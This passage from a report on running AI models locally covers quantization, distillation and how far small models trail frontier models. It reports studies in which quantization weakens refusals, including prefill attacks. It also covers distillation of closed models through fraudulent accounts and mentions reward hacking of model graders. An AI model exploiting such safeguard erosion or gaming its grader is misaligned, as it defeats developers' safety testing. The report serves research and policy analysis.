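The same weights would need about 74 GB at 16 bits each. The "1-bit" files use more than two bits per weight on average because they also store scales and keep the sensitive layers at higher precision. Unsloth suggests starting with a four-bit file on a 24 GB device, or a three-bit file on an 18 GB device if the conversation is short.

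### Whether quantization weakens safeguards

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test those refusals on the original weights. The quantized copies on people's laptops often come from someone else, who may have checked only that the model still gives good answers.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though a standard measure of text quality improved or barely dropped. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, including the worst, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than three percentage points in every model tested, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after further safety checks.

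Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters after simple four-bit rounding. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, down from 45.0% before quantization, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant only when Kaya supplied the first words of a cooperative answer. In that test, quantization raised its rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%, as scored by an automatic judge. The third model showed no significant change.

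Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights. These had almost no effect on average, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding. Q4_K_M produced neither change. This helps explain why studies of quantization and refusal disagree, and it makes test results for one four-bit version a poor guide to another.

Users can also save memory by quantizing the key-value cache, which can disrupt refusals too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that a Qwen model's refusals began to break down at six bits, while those of Llama and Gemma models held up until two. The Qwen model's ability to follow ordinary instructions also collapsed at six bits, so a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

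Accidental changes like these are of limited use to someone who wants harmful answers, since, as Kaya points out, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. These changes matter more for developers and regulators, because a safety test of the original model may not apply to the version most people run.

### Below three bits

At around two to three bits per weight, ordinary rounding stops working well. Unsloth compared compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B with the original over 32 tokens of output. A 9.8 GB file, which averages 2.9 bits per weight despite its "2-bit" label, scored about 25% for matching the original, and a smaller two-bit file scored below 10%. Unsloth warns that its one-bit versions of this model repeat themselves, sometimes return nothing and cannot use software tools reliably, though they can still answer short factual questions. Compression seems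 to harm larger models less. A one-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made with Unsloth's newest method, scored 54% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

Quantization reduces accuracy most on problems that need many steps of reasoning. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested the American company PrismML's one-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Its score fell from 41.5 to 37.2 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but from 41.4 to 0.7 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A long solution gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and later steps build on earlier ones. *Right On Q* (2026) found that models at two and three bits often repeat the same sentence or calculation until they reach the length limit. Further training on the model's own answers removed these loops on AIME and recovered part of the lost accuracy.

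PrismML has also applied ternary weights to a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* (September 2026) reports that the ternary version takes up 5.9 GB and keeps 98.2% of the original's average benchmark score. According to KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a German news report, each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale. A second version uses a simpler file layout and takes up 7.2 GB.

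Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, compared the 7.2 GB Bonsai 2 with a 17.9 GB four-bit version of the same original model. Bonsai 2 generated 78 tokens per second, compared with 42 for the four-bit model, and used less than half as much of the card's memory. Both models then had to identify which tool, mode and part of the conversation history each of 47 messages called for. The four-bit model got all three right for 19 messages and Bonsai 2 for 12. They chose the right tool equally often, but Bonsai 2 was much worse at recognising when a message referred to something earlier in the conversation. This was one small test with the models' reasoning mode switched off, so it can't show how much ability Bonsai 2 lost overall.

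PrismML's own later figures show larger losses on tasks that require a long series of actions. The table comes from its *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, published in November 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software faults, and AppWorld tests them on everyday tasks across several apps.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
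| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |

The September average of 98.2% did not include the last three benchmarks, so it did not reflect most of this damage. Bonsai 2.5 is the same size as Bonsai 2 but recovers most of the loss, which suggests that the floor depends on how developers compress a model as well as on the number of bits.

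For most home users, quantization to four or five bits cuts memory needs by a factor of three to four, with little loss on short tasks. Ternary weights could cut them by a further factor of nearly three. That would make some difference on phones. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* described an earlier model in the series as the first of its class to run on a phone. With a 5.9 GB model, a phone with 77 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate at most 13 tokens per second. Quantization can't shrink models much further, because even at one bit per weight plus scales, a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 3.8 GB. Fitting much more ability into the same memory therefore depends on getting more out of each weight.

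## Distillation and the training of small models

A 32-billion-parameter model takes up the same memory however capable it is, so an old graphics card can run better models each year as developers find better values for the same number of weights. They do this through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, through much longer training, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

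### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the real text. A teacher supplies more information because it calculates a probability for every possible next token. It first gives each candidate a score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

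qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and there are only three candidates:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 95.0% | 67% |
| Sydney | 5 | 4.7% | 24% |
| Perth | 2 | 0.2% | 9% |

At a temperature of 1, the student would learn little except "Canberra". At 3, it also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Perth. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error:

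loss = a · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)] + (1 − a) · [−log qₖ(1)]

Here p is the teacher's probabilities, q is the student's, and k is the correct token. The first bracket is smallest when the student's softened probabilities match the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the student gives the correct token a high probability at a temperature of 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the second. Softening shrinks the adjustments from the first bracket by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores them.

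Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained without its help made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number, its bias term for the digit 3, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

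### Learning from a teacher's written reasoning

The classic method needs the teacher's probabilities, and a hosted model usually returns only text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that this rules out classic distillation through an API. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that the teacher has written:

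1. The developer collects questions, preferably ones with known answers.
2. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer to each.
3. The developer discards wrong or badly written responses.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining text, one token at a time, using the ordinary training loss.

Each token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but the method works with any teacher that the developer can query. Written reasoning is valuable because it gives the student intermediate steps to imitate, including checks and abandoned attempts, which a bare answer lacks.

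DeepSeek used this method to train six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would yield 25%, it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. A very small model can apparently learn to work through a mathematics problem, but it has little room to store scientific knowledge.

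### Qwen2.5-32B with and without a teacher

Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B allow a fairly clean comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's chat version of September 2024 at 47% on GPQA Diamond. The version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 62% four months later. Both start from the same base model and need the same memory, so neither size nor initial training explains the 15-point gain.

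| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's chat version | 47.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 62.1 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 71.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it scored 55%, about half of the gain from distillation. The distilled model scored seven points higher, a difference of only about 14 of the test's 198 questions, but its lead was much larger on mathematics and programming.

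Some of the ability was probably in the base model already. Epoch AI also lists s1-32B, which academic researchers made by training the same Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, and which scored 59.6%. A model can't learn much science from a thousand examples, so the training must mostly have helped it make better use of what it had already learned. Developers can't expect to repeat that gain with every new teacher model.

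The distilled model also writes much longer answers. On a set of competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711. An RTX 3090 ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 44 tokens per second, and at that speed 8,793 tokens would take more than three minutes. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the gain in everyday use may be smaller.

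### Training small models for longer

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training computation. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained, was roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost:

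total operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

In their example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. By the formula, running it would take 5.2 × 10^22 operations, while running a 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 × 10^22. The smaller model needs extra training to match the larger one, but the developer still saves 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17% of the total for training and running.

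When a model is downloadable, users pay for inference, so making the model smaller doesn't directly save the developer money. But a smaller model fits on more people's machines, which gives the developer a good reason to overtrain it.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters to test whether extra text eventually stops helping. The smallest was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter and was still improving, though more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025, by which time recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

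### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve through its own attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model tries each question 16 times and a program checks the answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running the code. Each attempt then gets a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

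If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

This method raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without human examples of reasoning, from 15.6% to 77.9%. It works less well for tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably check the answer. If another model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

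Small models have more trouble learning through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A weak model also rarely gets a hard problem right, so it has few successes to learn from. DeepSeek later had better results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. So a small model can improve without a teacher if it starts out good enough, and distillation is one way to make it good enough. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its six distilled models but expected that it would improve them substantially.

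### What controls on large-scale training can still affect

DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still produce a worse model than distillation. Small models therefore depend heavily on large ones. If nobody could train better large models, small models would keep improving for a while as they caught up with the existing large models, and would then probably improve more slowly. Limits on large-scale training therefore affect what people can run on laptops, but only after a delay.

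Most of that delay is the wait for a suitable teacher, because training the student is quick. DeepSeek published its six students along with R1. If the 800,000 responses averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take a single H100 about a month at 30% of its peak speed. Eight H100s would take about four days. The US rule on chips in foreign data centres starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

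Training-compute thresholds are also a poor fit. By Sardana and colleagues' formula, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 operations, one fourteenth of the EU threshold. Even R1's base model, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would have missed both R1 and the models distilled from it.

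### Distilling closed models

A company that keeps its weights private might still help train its competitors' models, since anyone with an account can collect answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its rules. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

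The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026. In a memorandum reported in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies identify it. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the allegations were groundless and that American companies distil models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

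At least some of this distillation is publicly known. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation helps. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

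Interconnects takes a middle position. It estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It adds that reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own attempts, so a developer still needs a lot of computing power even with a good teacher model. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. That may be true of a programme to build a frontier competitor, but distilling one laptop-sized model from an existing base requires very few advanced chips.

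### Whether distilled models are inferior

The April memorandum states that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may appear comparable on some benchmarks. DeepSeek's own distilled models fit that description, since the 32-billion-parameter one scored nine points below R1 on GPQA Diamond.

A student can outperform its teacher if the developer filters out the teacher's mistakes, uses several teachers or adds reinforcement learning. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished security flaws, which developers could hardly have trained for. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that some people allege was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on a laptop after quantization, also beat it in some scenarios,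 whereas the previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the test. This was a small test in one field, and nobody has shown that either model learned from Opus. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a distilled model is worse than its teacher at everything.

### How far providers can prevent it

Providers can make their models harder to distill. Several already show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. Developers can partly get around this by asking the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as Anthropic found DeepSeek doing with Claude. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its reasoning so that it remained correct and readable but worked much less well as training data. They could also embed a hidden signature in the text that later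 identified student models trained on it.

Blocking accounts has not been enough either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, relays a further accusation by Anthropic that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. If the accusation is right, the operation began two months after Anthropic described its new defences and was larger than the three earlier ones combined.

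## How capable locally runnable models have become since 2023

Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from October 2023, scored 18% on the science test GPQA Diamond, worse than random guessing. In July 2025, a model that fits on one gaming graphics card scored 74%. Frontier models improved over the same period, so scores alone don't show whether local models were catching up. A better measure is the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a locally runnable model matching it.

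### Epoch AI's measurement of the lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag for models that fit entirely on a single gaming card. It first worked out how large such a model could be. Epoch set aside about 7 GB of the Nvidia RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 GB for other needs. The rest can hold about 27 billion parameters at roughly four bits each, and Epoch set the limit at 28 billion. It set the limit at 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.

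For each of four measures, Epoch then fitted one straight line to the best local scores over time and another to the best frontier scores, and calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
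| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined into one score | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch used these averages to conclude that local models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The index includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags partly measure the same thing. LM Arena has no fixed set of questions for developers to train on, which may be one reason its lag is longer.

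Local models' ratings on LM Arena were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. The best local model in August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, was rated 1,382, and GPT-5 was rated 1,461. Under the Elo formula behind the ratings, that 79-point difference means users would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

### Individual lags on GPQA Diamond

Epoch's data also gives the lag for individual scores. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, reached 74% on 15 July 2025. OpenAI's o1 was the first frontier model at that level, scoring 75% when it was released on 5 December 2024. The lag is 222 days, or 7.3 months. The table shows the same calculation for earlier models within Epoch's size limits.

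| Date | Local model | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 18% | – | – |
| April 2024 | Phi-3 Medium, 14B | 33% | Claude 2, July 2023 | 9.4 months |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 36% | GPT-4 preview, November 2023 | 7.6 months |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 57.5% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.0 months |
| March 2025 | EXAONE Deep 32B | 66.1% | o1, December 2024 | 3.5 months |
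| April 2025 | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 15B | 68.9% | o1, December 2024 | 4.8 months |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% | o1, December 2024 | 7.3 months |

The lag varies because the frontier moves in jumps. The release of o1 raised the best score from 62% to 75%, and local models needed seven months to match most of that gain. By then xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%.

Epoch's size limits may be too high in some cases and too low in others. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch estimates that the cache would then take up 15 GiB. By Epoch's formula, that would lower the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs such as Qwen3.6 need a much smaller cache, so this matters less than it did in 2025. Epoch also left out models that keep part of their weights in ordinary memory because it expected them to run slowly, but that is true mainly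 of dense models. Including the models it left out would shorten the lag a little.

### The lag in December 2026

The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Version 5 of its index, launched on 27 October 2026, gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Much of the index consists of agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

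Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 on this version, according to the Chinese technology news report *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (智东西, 2026). That is the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Three other models small enough to run on a gaming card score 20: Qwen3.8-27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B, and Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines. Among larger models, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which is less capable than GPT-6 Astra, scores 28.

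These scores are difficult to compare with older ones because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. Qwen 3.8 27B, which now scores 20, scored 52 in August (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. In early November, only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that Artificial Analysis covers had a version 5 score, and most of the older models needed to calculate the lag directly were not among them.

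Gaps between models tested on the same version are easier to compare. In the table below, the first row uses data from Epoch and the second uses data from Artificial Analysis (2026). The third combines Willison's figure with the score Artificial Analysis (2026) published for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

| Date | Best model for a gaming card | Frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507: 53 | GPT-5: 69 | 16 |
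| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B: 42 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4: 57 | 15 |
| August–September 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B: 52 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | 14 |

The gap for December has to be estimated. Later in September, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, which had a harder test of command-line work and a new set of office-automation tasks. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53, and the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open-weight model, fell from 53 to 36, so the gap between them grew from 13 points to 17. Qwen3.8-27B had been one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the harder tests affected the two models equally, Qwen3.8-27B was about 18 points behind Fable 5.1. Qwen4 scores five points higher than Qwen3.8-27B on version 5, which would put it about 13 points behind Fable 5.1.

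This figure is rough because version 5 changed other tests too. It probably also understates the gap to today's best models. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 in late October, and stronger models have followed.

Two other models help to estimate the lag in months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, found that GLM-5.2 had overtaken GPT-5.2, a frontier model from December 2025, on a set of agent benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2 on the August index, so it was probably close to GPT-5.2's level too, about eight months after GPT-5.2 came out. Qwen4 is better still, which suggests that its lag is less than twelve months.

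The other is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. It was ten points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on the older index, and Qwen4 has gained only five. Harder tests have also tended to widen such gaps. Qwen4 therefore probably still trails a model that is about six months old. These comparisons put the December 2026 lag at roughly 6 to 12 months, the same range that Epoch found in 2025.

### Models small enough for a phone

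Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, is about the largest model that a phone can run at a usable speed. It scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had reached nearly 11 months earlier, in September 2024. In January 2025, a similar score had required the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Hunyuan 4B was much further behind on MMLU-Pro, which tests a broader range of knowledge. It scored 52%. Claude 3 Opus, the first frontier model in Epoch's data to pass that score, had done so 17 months earlier. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 74%. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, like Hunyuan 4B, was better at reasoning than at recalling facts.

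Small models improved quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the smallest models of the Qwen3.5 generation in March.

| Model size | Score | Previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27 | 18 |
| 2 billion | 16 | 13 |
| 0.8 billion | 9 | 6.5 |

The frontier score that spring was 57. On a phone, the four-billion-parameter model was 30 points behind, twice the gap for a gaming card, and the two-billion-parameter model was 41 points behind. The four-billion-parameter model still scored far above the 10 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) scored by Gemma 3 27B, which Google had released a year earlier for gaming-card-sized hardware.

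Such scores also depend on long answers. Each of the small Qwen3.5 models generated more than 230 million tokens during the tests, far more than frontier models did. At 31 tokens per second, a phone would need nearly three months to generate that many.

Without long reasoning, the lag behind frontier models is longer. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists that small Google model at 54.9% on GPQA Diamond in April 2026. Frontier models had passed that score 19 months earlier. A heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model such as Bonsai 2.5 might score higher on a phone, but run more slowly.

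### Why the lag is longer than for open-weight models in general

Reports that open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier usually refer to the largest ones, which need a server. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models of any size had lagged by three months on average since January 2023. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it put the average lag at four months and the gap at 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

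The four-month figure can count an open-weight model as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower than the frontier model's. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. If Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

On the same index, the locally runnable Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Epoch tested in its hosted version, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That was above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released twelve months earlier, and below OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. The lag was therefore about 10 to 12 months, compared with six for open-weight models of any size on the stricter definition. This estimate is quite uncertain, since Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151.

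Locally runnable models trail the frontier by at least as long as open-weight models in general do on the same measure, because every downloadable local model is also an open-weight model. Their lag is longer mainly because they must be small enough to run on consumer hardware. In April 2026 the frontier scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model 51, and the best model with up to 32 billion parameters 42. The small model was nine points behind the best open-weight model, which was six points behind the frontier. Larger models can store more facts, and a distilled model cannot be trained until the larger model it learns from exists.

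The performance gap between small and large models can shrink, though. By August, Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of the far larger GLM-5.2. It still trailed the best open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but needed a small fraction of the memory.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster in each generation. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. For reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. For agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 in six.

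This is compatible with Epoch's finding that the lag has grown slightly, because Cloutier and colleagues time how long it takes to reach one fixed target, while Epoch compares open models with a moving frontier. Closed developers now release new models much more often. Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week as GPT-5.5, which was already well ahead of Opus 4.5.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

A model can score higher on a well-known test if its developers trained it on very similar tasks or failed to remove the test questions from its training data. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies that served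 faulty or degraded copies of open models to the testers.

Those figures are for open-weight models of any size. If private tests also add about four months to the lag for locally runnable models, the range of 6 to 12 months becomes 10 to 16. The increase may be larger for small models, which Epoch considers especially likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. But tuning does not explain all their progress, since a small Qwen model also did well on Lebovic's unpublished hacking scenarios.

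Long agent tasks reveal weaknesses that short questions miss. Qwen4 scored 61.8 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 58.7, but it scored only 16.1 to Flash-Next's 27.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, where a change to a program gets no credit if it fails any essential check. The larger model also did better at command-line work and difficult science questions.

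The difference is even larger on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists $463 for that local-sized model and a record of $16,843. This shows how far apart two models can be when mistakes accumulate over a long task, but it doesn't measure a lag in time, because the record-holder may be much newer.

Quantization may also make the true lag longer than Epoch's estimate. Epoch assumed four-bit weights when deciding which models fit on a card, but most of its scores came from hosted copies, which usually run at higher precision. Frontier scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 31% to 87% between June 2023 and July 2025, or about 2.2 points a month. At that rate, a two-point loss from quantization would add about one month to the lag. Four-bit models generally lose less than that on short questions and more on long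 documents, so the correction is probably small for GPQA and larger for agent tasks.

Hosted copies of the same model also vary in accuracy. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much accuracy different hosts preserve, and it lists quantization as one cause of loss. A home user's copy may perform better or worse than the one tested for the published score.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a model useful at work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

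Most of these problems make local models look closer to the frontier than they are. Another problem, which Epoch points out, is that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. A lag measured against public models therefore understates how far local models are behind those companies' internal models.

### How the gap can widen while the lag stays the same

A stable lag does not mean a stable difference in ability. If local models always match the frontier of ten months ago, the difference equals whatever the frontier has gained in those ten months:

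gap in ability = lag × frontier's average rate of improvement over that time

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-month lag now means a gap nearly twice as large as it did in late February 2026. The best general-purpose model with wide public access at that time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. Ten months earlier o3 had scored 147.3, so a local model exactly ten months behind would have trailed by about 9 points. The best score is now 173, and the best score ten months ago, in early February 2026, was about 156. A local model with the same lag would now trail by about 17 points.

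The gap grew because frontier models began improving faster. The best scores rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and have risen by at least 1.8 points a month since. At that rate, a local model would have to shorten its lag to about five months to keep the gap at 9 points.

Many benchmarks obscure this effect. Scores on GPQA Diamond cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between models shrinks as the best ones approach that limit. Mistral 7B was 17 points behind the frontier in October 2023, and EXAONE 4.0 was 13 points behind in July 2025, although the later lag was about average. The Artificial Analysis index has the opposite problem because each new version stretches the scale again.

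The lag indicates how long a government has after a dangerous ability appears at the frontier before it reaches home computers. The gap indicates how much stronger the models available to defenders, companies and governments are than the ones anyone can run in private. If the frontier keeps accelerating, that advantage grows, but local models also gain more ability each year.

### What local models still cannot match

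The clearest difference in late 2026 is in long professional projects. AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted office test in version 5 of the index, gives a model 91 tasks from four business projects that each span several weeks. The model has to search thousands of files, including spreadsheets, interview transcripts and chat records, and produce finished documents. It can take up to 500 steps on a task and cannot ask anyone for help.

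The best hosted models are also strong across many professions. In early November, Artificial Analysis compared fifteen leading models in finance, business strategy, law, medicine, engineering and economics. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all six, scoring 58 to 65. None of the fifteen fits on a gaming card. The closest to fitting was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 37 to 49. Its predecessor fits on a desktop AI box only when heavily compressed.

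Local models can do parts of this work. For example, experienced programmers use 27-billion-parameter models for routine coding and check the results closely. No local model matches the best hosted ones at carrying a large project through many steps with little supervision.

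## What one machine cannot do: the limits set by test-time compute

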